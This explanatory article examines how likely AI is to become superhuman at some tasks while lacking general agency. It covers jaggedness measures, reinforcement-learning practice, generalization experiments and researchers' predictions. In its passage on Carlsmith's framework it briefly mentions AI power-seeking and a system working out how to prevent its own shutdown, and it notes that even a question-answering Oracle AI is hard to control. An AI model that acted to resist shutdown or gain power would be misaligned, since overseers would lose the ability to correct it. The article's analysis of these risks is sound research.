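# AI that is superhuman at some tasks but lacks general agency: how likely it is, what it would endanger, and what safety work it would call for

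## What it means for AI to be superhuman without general agency

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is narrowly superhuman when it beats the best people at some valuable tasks but falls well below competent people at others. Chess programs have fitted this description for decades. General agency is the ability to pursue open-ended goals over long periods in unfamiliar settings, and to plan, learn and recover from failure without relying on others to do these things. A person who moves to a foreign city and builds a business there is exercising general agency. In the narrow scenario, AI becomes superhuman at many more tasks, perhaps including most of mathematics and biology, but still lacks general agency for a decade or more.

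Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to be superhuman at some tasks but lack general agency. The answer matters for safety because some of the feared harms require an agent, while others require only a person using a powerful tool. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "general", "agent" and "plateau" each have several meanings, and people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes using different ones.

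### Breadth and autonomy

Breadth is the range of tasks a system does well, and autonomy is its capacity to act without outside direction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) rates each on a scale from 0 to 5. On the scale for breadth, which the paper calls generality, a system at level 0 has no ability, one at level 1 can handle a single game, one at level 2 can handle a family of related tasks, and one at level 5 can handle the full range of human cognitive work. The scale for autonomy runs from complete dependence on a human principal to action with no oversight.

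In practice, a more autonomous system can be less broad. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo driverless car 4 for autonomy and 2 for breadth, and the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 2 for autonomy and 3 for breadth. The car does one kind of task almost unaided, while the chatbot does many kinds but needs a person's input at every turn. The table extends their scales to five other examples. These levels are rough, since the chess engine's are the ones they gave AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the coding agent's start from those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software tools.

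| Example | Breadth | Autonomy | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 1 | 3 | The game and the decision to play it |
| Protein-structure predictor | 1 | 1 | The molecule, the question and every use of the answer |
| Model that proves theorems | 2 | 3 | The statement to prove and the judgement that it matters |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3–4 | The assignment, access to machines, review of the result |
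| Human manager | 4 | 4 | A broad mandate and occasional correction |

A chess engine scores about as high for autonomy as a coding agent because the scale measures independence within a system's own domain, and nobody has to guide a chess engine between moves. Autonomy alone is therefore not general agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate the complexity of a system's goals, with the top level reserved for systems that can set their own goals and interpret vague ones. A system with general agency would score near the top of all three scales. They note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. "Narrow" therefore describes a whole system, tools included, and a model that looks narrow in a chat window may look less so when connected to a browser and a command line.

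Breadth does not by definition include agency either. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten groups of human cognitive abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this definition leaves out autonomous agency. A system could in principle score 100% and still do nothing until someone typed a request, so an announcement that AGI had arrived by this definition would not refute the narrow scenario.

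### Jaggedness

An average score also hides how uneven AI abilities are. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness, meaning large differences in a system's ability between tasks that people find about equally hard. Ethan Mollick, in *The Shape of AI*, recalls coining "jagged frontier" with his co-authors in 2023. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts their field experiment, in which management consultants with an AI model's help did much better on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. Helen Toner gave a starker example in her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

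People are uneven too, so a measure of jaggedness needs a human baseline. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one. For each task *i*, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

They cap each result at a limit such as plus or minus 3, so that one extreme score cannot dominate the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across all tasks. It is zero for a system that is above or below people by the same amount at every task. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was better at both tasks and less jagged,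 scoring 2.29 and 0.47 above average for an index of 0.91.

Two tasks cannot establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer them only to illustrate the method. The cap is a bigger problem here. A chess engine's lead over the average person is far larger than three standard deviations, so the index understates how uneven a system is when it is superhuman at something. Their idea of generality as a floor, a baseline of ability beneath a system's strongest abilities, is more useful here. In the narrow scenario, the strongest abilities keep improving while the floor stays too low for general agency.

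The floor should matter so much to an agent because a single uncorrected error can ruin a long job. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) stresses metacognition, which means monitoring one's own performance and correcting it when something goes wrong. It presumes that gaps of this kind underlie jagged intelligence and hold back the move from chatbots to full agents. Some arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, but never notices its errors, finishes the job 37% of the time. A person who gets only 95% of the steps right, but corrects nine errors in ten, finishes it about 61% of the time.

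The causes of jaggedness are less clear than its effects. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied a network trained on an artificial task with two layers. The lower layer computes sums from a board of records. The upper layer combines one of those sums with a mode carried over from earlier boards to set the odds for the next board. Learning the upper layer taught the network only a patchy version of the lower one, which explained part of its failures. Nobody can yet analyze a large commercial model this way, because nobody knows which intermediate quantities its tasks require.

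### The parts of general agency

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the idea of a dangerous agent into three properties.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition. Planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not show that a language model plans in this sense, because it may not be using the plan to get anything done. Strategic awareness means that the model of the world used for planning includes the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith tests for this by asking whether the system could work out, about as well as people can, what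 would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent its own shutdown. The system must also use that understanding when it plans.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo plans, but it models nothing beyond the Go board. A language model may have learned enough about politics and computing to pass Carlsmith's test as an exam question without using that knowledge to choose what to do.

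A system can have Carlsmith's three properties without having general agency. It can qualify even if it has no standing goals beyond the tasks it is assigned, does not learn after its release, and can act only by answering questions. General agency also requires persistence, learning and recovery from failure, so a system could have all three properties during one assignment and still be very bad at running a shop for a year. Evidence that AI lacks general agency is therefore less reassuring than evidence that it does not plan or has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith suspects that unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

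### Why "plateau" is the wrong word

People often describe the narrow scenario as a plateau, which suggests that progress stops. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, helped popularize the term with a 2023 essay about large language models (LLMs), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. LLMs are the systems behind today's chatbots, and they learn from huge amounts of text. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the term. He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau but still will not take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the one from 2023. He had meant that LLMs may or may not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and that those others are important enough to keep LLMs from becoming transformative.

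Byrnes allowed that one could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would stay at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. But that score depends heavily on the test. It would be 100% without the trivia, and it would rise every year if the chess were graded by playing strength. A flat score on a mixed test is therefore little evidence for the narrow scenario, and improvement in mathematics doesn't count against it. The relevant trend is progress in the abilities that agents need and AI lacks.

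The word "plateau" does fit one scenario, in which developers run out of data or computing power and progress slows at everything. Byrnes mentions this as one of two common reasons to doubt LLMs. The other is a theoretical belief that they are built wrong for the job.

His doubts are limited to LLMs. He expects some other kind of AI to transform the world eventually, and he thinks 10 or 20 years is more than enough time for researchers to invent and scale up new techniques. So someone can share all his doubts and still reject the narrow scenario, which requires every approach to fall short for a decade or more.

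### Three reasons AI might stay narrow

Current methods may be unable to produce general agency. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, 2026). Such a limit would apply to every developer, regardless of resources or caution, but only until someone finds a method without it.

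AI may also stay narrow because nobody needs a unified agent. Carlsmith notes that translating languages or classifying proteins does not seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at present levels of performance, and that the same may be true of all or most valuable tasks. In that case, people could keep using separate tools for separate tasks. They would have a reason to switch once a single agent could do the work more cheaply than a set of tools and the people who operate them.

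People might also forbid general agents, or decline to build them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that full autonomy is not a desirable goal, because the human principal loses control, unless the system is well aligned and both its abilities and its reach are tightly limited. A ban is only as strong as its weakest enforcement. It also makes most sense if general agents are feasible, which means that someone could still build one.

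Each reason has different evidence. Failures on long, unfamiliar tasks are evidence about the limits of the methods, firms' purchases are evidence about demand, and laws and treaties are evidence about prohibition. The reasons can reinforce one another, since an unreliable agent is a poor product, and a product that few people want is easier to ban.

### Narrow and still transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition concerns effects, so AI without goals could meet it, just as the steam engine transformed society without having goals. People can also supply what a narrow system lacks. A company and its superhuman chemistry tool together have all of Carlsmith's properties, because the tool provides the capability and the company plans and understands power.

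Byrnes nonetheless thinks that the missing abilities would keep LLMs from being transformative, whereas Toner holds that lasting jaggedness is compatible with great disruption even in the short run. Who is right depends mainly on how much of the work people must still do. If they must do a tenth of it at the old speed, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process at most ten times faster, and if they must do half, at most twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up of drug development would revolutionize medicine, while a twofold one would be a welcome but much smaller improvement. Toner expects the human share to differ greatly between fields, with some abilities easy to scale up a hundred thousandfold while others remain slow and laborious, which makes a patchy transformation more likely than a uniform one.

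### Where the debate came from

The modern debate took shape in 2012, when Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* analysed an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this was hard to control. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that AI need not be an agent at all. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky called the first design "tool" AI, and Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished tools and oracles from "genies", which carry out a command and wait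 for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range aims on their own. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom counted the pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle, and thought that each type could more or less emulate the others. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) considered the whole economy instead of a single machine, and described agents as one product among many AI services.

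*Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) lists three open disputes: how far current methods can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether AI will basically remain a tool. On the last question, some researchers hold that AI will excel only where it can practise at length against a quick and correct score, as in mathematics and code. Others think that today's methods lack a kind of lasting learning from experience that any system needs to cope for long in unfamiliar settings. A view close to Drexler's is that specialized tools and services will do the world's work, and that a unified agent would add little. Gwern and others disagree with all of these views, and argue that general agency will arrive because people have strong reasons to turn their tools into agents. Some people are less concerned with predicting whether AI will stay narrow than with getting companies and governments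 to keep it narrow on purpose.

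## The view that AI excels only where it can practise and be checked

AI's fastest recent gains have come in mathematics and programming. In both fields a computer can check an answer within seconds or minutes, so a model can practise millions of times without a person checking its work. Some researchers think this explains most of what AI is good and bad at, and expect much slower improvement on tasks that can't be scored quickly, cheaply and correctly.

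### How a model practises

A language model first learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trains it by trial and error. The developer gives the model a problem and collects several attempts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make attempts like the better ones more likely and those like the worse ones less likely. The developer then repeats the process with new problems.

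The scoring method depends on the task. In the training process that *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes, a program compares mathematical answers with a known solution and runs code against a set of tests. A second AI model scores answers that can be worded in many ways.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a common formula for the weight *A* of attempt *i*, where *R* is its score:

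*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 64 attempts have about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of including at least one success. If exactly one attempt succeeds, the formula gives it a weight of +7.9 and each failure a weight of −0.13, so the adjustment mostly strengthens whatever worked. Once the success rate reaches 10%, 64 attempts will almost always include a success, and learning speeds up.

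If every attempt at a problem fails, the attempts all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with eight attempts per problem and a 10% success rate, 43% of problems are wasted in this way. They reduce the waste by giving partial credit. A program that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25, or zero if it breaks something that worked before.

All this takes an enormous number of attempts. Even an academic experiment on a fairly small model, reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used about 1.6 million attempts, over 200 rounds of training with 512 problems per round and 16 attempts at each problem.

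Now suppose the task is to decide whether a company should enter a new market. The result takes a year to appear and depends partly on luck. If good decisions succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 50%, an analyst would need nearly 400 results of each kind to tell them apart reliably. The company also cannot make the same decision 64 times, because the first attempt changes both the company and the market.

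### Reed's case that most work offers no practice

In his essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed uses this contrast to respond to the forecast that AI will soon automate AI research and then quickly become superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed starts from the premise that getting good at most things requires practising them. He points to how companies now improve their models. At Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments for AI, one engineer may spend a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. Reed doubts that anyone would work this way if practising a few tasks made a model good at all the others.

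A small experiment shows how closely a model's abilities can match its training. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), Aatish Bhatia trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from a million solutions to random boards. It solved 99.9% of 3,000 random test boards, but it failed on a board that was one move from finished. Given an already finished board, it made a few moves and then tried an impossible one. It gave its initial mistakes a probability of over 97%.

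Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none that close. Every solution passed through a board one move from the end, but only after a run of earlier moves.

Bhatia's puzzle model was tiny and learned by imitation, without trial and error. Adding easy boards to its training data would probably fix its weakness, which also fits Reed's argument, because anyone can generate as many puzzle boards as they like. Much larger models have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find elementary. The best five got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across closely related versions of a question.

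His second premise is that practice data does not exist for most work. The internet holds a vast record of programmers at work, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to its present level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most tasks are in that position now. *Cognitive Dark Matter* makes a similar claim about mental abilities. It attributes jaggedness to a missing training signal for functions such as lifelong learning and social reasoning, which shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour.

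Reed illustrates the gap between writing and doing with the card game Dominion. Anthropic's model Claude writes persuasive advice about the game but, he says, isn't great at playing it. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of on games. The example supports his point less than he wants, because Dominion has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a developer who wanted to could have a model play it millions of times. Two of his other examples, closing an investment round and negotiating with an armed group, can't be practised that way.

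One reply is that AI might learn to do more with less data. Gwern notes that people seem to learn from orders of magnitude less data than neural networks do, and that nobody has satisfactorily explained why. The human example suggests that AI has a lot of room to improve. Reed answers that efficiency cannot help when the amount of relevant data is zero. But the amount is zero only if data must come from the exact task to be relevant. A newly elected president who has never held the office relies on experience of campaigns, committees and arguments. An efficient learner might do the same with the data that companies already have.

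### Simulations and AI graders

If the data does not exist, a company might try to generate it. Reed's third premise is that simulation cannot supply the missing data, and he gives two reasons.

One is that a developer without access to the real task cannot tell whether a model is improving at it. As evidence, Reed cites *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR asked four people who maintain three software projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed an automatic check, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. That adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted.

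Reed describes the graders as AI, but they were ordinary software tests. METR also doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The models had one try and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some reject good solutions because they were written to confirm one particular change. Coding ability has risen very quickly despite these flaws, so an imperfect check is evidently good enough for models to learn a great deal from. Reed's argument therefore needs the stronger claim that checks in other fields are much worse.

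AI graders are the main hope for those fields. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared them with exact checks by training copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics with an exact check, and its win rate in a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Another practised conversation, scored by an AI grader that had learned from human preferences, and its win rate rose to 61.2%. The conversation copy also did almost as well at mathematics, scoring 79.2% on a standard test against 79.8% for the copy that had practised it.

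So training does not always need a correct answer to check against. But the judge in the conversation test was an AI model, and a grader trained on what people like will reward advice that looks good, which was Reed's complaint about Dominion. For business strategy, someone still has to find out whether the plans the grader scores highest make money.

Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, concerns markets. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that nobody knows what millions of customers want until they reveal it by choosing. In his view, this data comes into being only when a product goes on sale, so even a clever system couldn't deduce it beforehand. He compares an AI confined to a data centre to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning, and his plans are useless within minutes because the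 other players do things he hadn't expected.

This argument is convincing about elections and consumer products, which depend on people's changing preferences. It is much weaker in engineering, because the laws of physics stay the same, and in any field where a rough simulation lets a beginner start with some competence and learn the rest on the job.

Reed concludes that AI cannot become broadly superhuman until companies have used it throughout the economy and collected the results. He considers another possibility, continual learning, in which a system makes lasting improvements from experience after it is deployed. A system that learned fast enough would need no practice data in advance. Reed argues that researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. That seems too strong, because they could test a method on unfamiliar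 games, programming languages and scientific datasets, and then see how quickly it learned real jobs. Some of the learning would still happen at work, as Reed says, but it might take weeks, while he expects a long and laborious process.

### Obstacles that more practice would not remove

The difficulty of checking is only one of several explanations Toner offers for jaggedness. Her example is choosing summer camps for two or three children, which demands no great intellect, but the resulting schedule is hard to score.

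Another obstacle is context that is hard to write down. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's input, but Toner's colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University has to know which guidance documents are out of date, how to use several awkward computer systems, and whom to call for an exception. A model could be brilliant at accounting and still fail at this job without that knowledge.

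Some settings also contain adversaries. Nobody is trying to make a chemist's AI assistant fail, but some people will try to make a public-facing system fail, and a military enemy has every reason to trick the system it faces. Physical work is also difficult. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work, and builds another, and one piece of his equipment had a takeaway container taped to it. A remote adviser could in theory help him by video, but Toner doubts that an AI system without decades of hands-on experience would do this well.

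Her last example is relationships. AI can already build rapport with one person by text, but running a video call among people with conflicting aims, or earning a supplier's trust over several years, takes different skills.

These obstacles have different remedies. Better access to files and colleagues would help with context, and robots would help in the laboratory. Adversaries are harder to deal with because they adapt to whatever a model has learned. So AI could remain jagged even if the practice problem were solved. Toner doesn't think any of the obstacles is permanent, and she thinks AI could stay jagged and still eventually surpass people at most or all tasks.

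### Whether practice at one task improves others

Missing data would matter much less if practising some tasks also made models better at tasks they hadn't practised. Researchers have tested this by training models on mathematics alone and then testing them on other kinds of tasks.

One of the most favourable results comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and another to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. The scores are percentages.

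| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

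Trial and error on mathematics improved every other score in the table, whereas imitation lowered several. The large gain in planning calls for some caution, because the original model had little training in answering questions and both copies may have gained partly by learning to give answers in the expected form. The improvement on medical questions was small.

Other experiments found less improvement outside the fields used in training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions they had been trained from. Reinforcement learning had raised scores by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields it covered and lowered them by 3.19 points elsewhere. The researchers then trained three copies of a very small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects. Training on mathematics helped with code,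 but neither mathematics nor code helped with questions that depended on knowledge of law, finance or medicine. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise found steady gains on new mathematics problems but only marginal ones in code and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

The choice of starting model explains some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other declined. Training made Qwen use some strategies more and others less, and the average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 across 240 questions. This may explain the mixed results, because a model would improve on tasks that suit the strategies it now uses more and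 get worse on tasks that need the others. Training may also have added new strategies, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used one that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question. But the model may already have been able to use those strategies and done so only rarely.

General working habits seem to carry over to new subjects more easily than knowledge does. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that training on short worked solutions to maths problems did little for other kinds of reasoning and often harmed them. But a model trained on just 817 long solutions, which included checking and correcting the work, improved by about 10% on science questions and 12% on logic, relative to its earlier scores. It also began to reason at greater length in other subjects.

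Mehta and colleagues report something similar for coding agents. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 programming tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks. Its scores rose on all six, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The biggest rise, though only from 1 success in 20 to 5, came on projects that take many hours, longer than anything in the training. Before this training, the model typically failed by a small margin, for example by forgetting a requirement or testing only the cases its program already handled. Afterwards it made fewer such mistakes. The researchers conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of programming. They also cite their earlier experiment, in which practice at office work, with no programming, raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%. They work for Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind and so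 has an interest in the result.

### Which premise matters most

Reed's argument depends most on the premise that a model must practise a particular task to become good at it. He is largely right that practice data for most work does not exist, and right that nobody can fully simulate voters or customers, but neither point would matter much if a model could become good at a job by practising other things.

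The experiments support a weaker version of that premise. Practice reliably improves closely related tasks, but its effect on distant ones is unpredictable. Most of the evidence comes from small models and narrow training, and it may not apply to the largest models, which are trained on a much wider range of tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that most open research trains on a single field and reports gains in that field, so there is little public evidence on broad training. A reader of Reed's essay raised a related worry that the ability to generalize can appear suddenly after long training without it. Nobody knows how much training that would take for the skills in question.

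Even if Reed is right, his conclusion is about being superhuman at everything, and general agency requires much less. Competent people have general agency without being the best in the world at anything. It requires planning and recovering from mistakes, which are closer to the working habits that spread in these experiments than to the specialist knowledge that did not. An AI system could learn such habits from programming and office work and still be a poor politician. Reed's argument is therefore a better reason to expect jagged abilities than to expect a lasting lack of general agency.

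It also leaves open how long the gaps would last. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. AI companies can gather experience from their customers, act as their own customers in fields such as software and marketing, or hire workers and record what they do. A company can also train a single model on the experience of thousands of copies in different workplaces, which no human apprentice can match. The narrow scenario requires this process to take a decade or more, but Reed doesn't estimate how long it would take.

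## The view that today's methods lack a kind of learning that agents need

Reed attributes AI's uneven abilities to a shortage of practice. Other researchers doubt that any amount of practice would be enough, because they think language models can't learn in the way an agent needs to. They expect a different design to supply what is missing. Byrnes has argued for this view at length, and Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet hold versions of it. The four disagree about what is missing, so evidence against one version may not weaken the others.

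### Learning that changes the learner

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and then normally leave fixed. The model can use whatever is in its input, such as a manual or its own notes, but it retains none of this after the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that better notes would not make up for a lack of continual learning, by which he means learning that installs new concepts, keeps building on them, and discovers things that nobody has demonstrated. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

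Byrnes proposes a test in which a developer removes linear algebra, and everything derived from it, from a model's training data, then gives the trained model linear algebra textbooks in its input and asks hard questions that the books don't directly answer. He strongly predicts that the model would fail, because it produces each word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and ideas like eigenvectors make sense only to someone who already understands matrices, which itself takes several steps. A student's brain changes as she reads, which makes the next page easier, but the model's weights stay the same, so the textbook would remain as unfamiliar as when it started.

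One reader replied that a model can write explanations for itself as it works, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write the kind it can use most easily. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. The reader also doubted that automating AI research would require learning new fields, since so many easy improvements remain in existing fields.

Nobody had run the test when Byrnes described it. Success would be strong evidence against his theory, but failure would be harder to interpret because the filter would also remove much of modern physics, statistics and computing.

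His argument applies only to models with fixed weights. Developers could write software that keeps retraining a model on its own experience, and he leaves open whether that would work. Such retraining now often damages what the model knew, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a solution may be closer than most people assume. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long inputs and good memory systems are enough for most practical purposes, without any change to the weights. If either is right, language models could close this gap without a new kind of AI.

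### Byrnes's wider case, and what he withholds

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the gap is more fundamental, because intelligence has a fairly simple core that the human brain has and language models lack. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first. If people were like today's AI, Byrnes writes, they could do parts of running a company but would need angels to step in repeatedly and assign the next task.

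He predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. Hardly any person could do this, so a model could have general agency for years without proving him wrong.

Reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts, but Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that it adds very little to what they learn by imitating text. He estimates that even if it took half of all training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right 10% of the time will essentially never solve it. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), although it could already take every step before that training.

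That example also shows that the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. Going from never doing something to doing it a third of the time is a very large practical change. As a reader of the essay pointed out, a few hundred lines of code can contain a learning algorithm, while a million facts about pastry shops add nothing to a model's ability to reason.

Byrnes is more convincing about where a system's concepts come from. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, taught itself Go from scratch and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game within days. Language models, by contrast, start from human mathematics, and when one disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, mathematicians could follow the argument with concepts they already had or could find in textbooks. A model that built up a new field over many steps, as people built number theory over 200 years, would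 be much stronger evidence against his view.

He has not published his full case. He explained in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that publishing his ideas about what powerful AI requires could bring dangerous AI sooner if they are right, and that nothing is lost by keeping them private if they are wrong. This is a reasonable policy, but nobody can check an argument they haven't seen, so his confidence shouldn't count for much. He also admits that he finds it hard to derive concrete predictions from the supposed limitation.

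### What others think is missing

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, thinks AI needs a world model, which is an internal simulation that predicts what each possible action would lead to. A system could learn this model largely from video and other sensory data, then plan by comparing the predicted results. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but not from language models. A language model that could plan reliably in unfamiliar physical settings, without a separate world model, would be evidence against his view.

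Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing part is learning from the results of one's own actions in pursuit of a goal. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, while an agent has to learn what will happen. A model that mastered an unfamiliar job with almost no trial and error would refute him, but one that succeeded after a lot of reinforcement learning would not, because he recommends learning by trial and error.

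Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so a high score after heavy training shows little of it. He thinks language models mainly reuse stored patterns and need a way to assemble a new program for each new problem. His company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with a search through possible programs. A language model that learned new kinds of tasks from as few examples as people need would be evidence against his view. Models now solve most of the ARC-AGI puzzles he designed to test this ability.

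Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more concerned with measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure how it thinks. She would borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Her doubts about models' reasoning would be much weaker if models kept succeeding after testers removed every such shortcut. Her view does not require that today's methods lack an algorithm, and it should make people cautious about what they conclude from striking failures as well as successes.

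### The record of predictions

These researchers have been making predictions for years, with mixed results.

| Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | LeCun: machines will learn mostly by predicting data, with reinforcement learning a small addition | Developers train language models this way |
| January 2022 | LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong by 2023 |
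| 2023 | LeCun: errors will build up and ruin long answers | Models now write long proofs and programs |
| April 2023 | Byrnes: no transformative AI in 2023, and probably none in 2024 | Correct |
| June 2024 | Chollet: language models alone won't cope with unfamiliar puzzles | OpenAI's o3 solved most of his original set within six months |
| June 2025 | Byrnes: language models will never build a billion-dollar company unaided | Open |
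| March 2026 | Byrnes: a model can't master linear algebra from textbooks in its input | Nobody had tried it at the time |

LeCun deserves credit for his 2016 comparison of learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. *Lecture 5*, from a course on training language models, notes that modern training still has roughly that structure.

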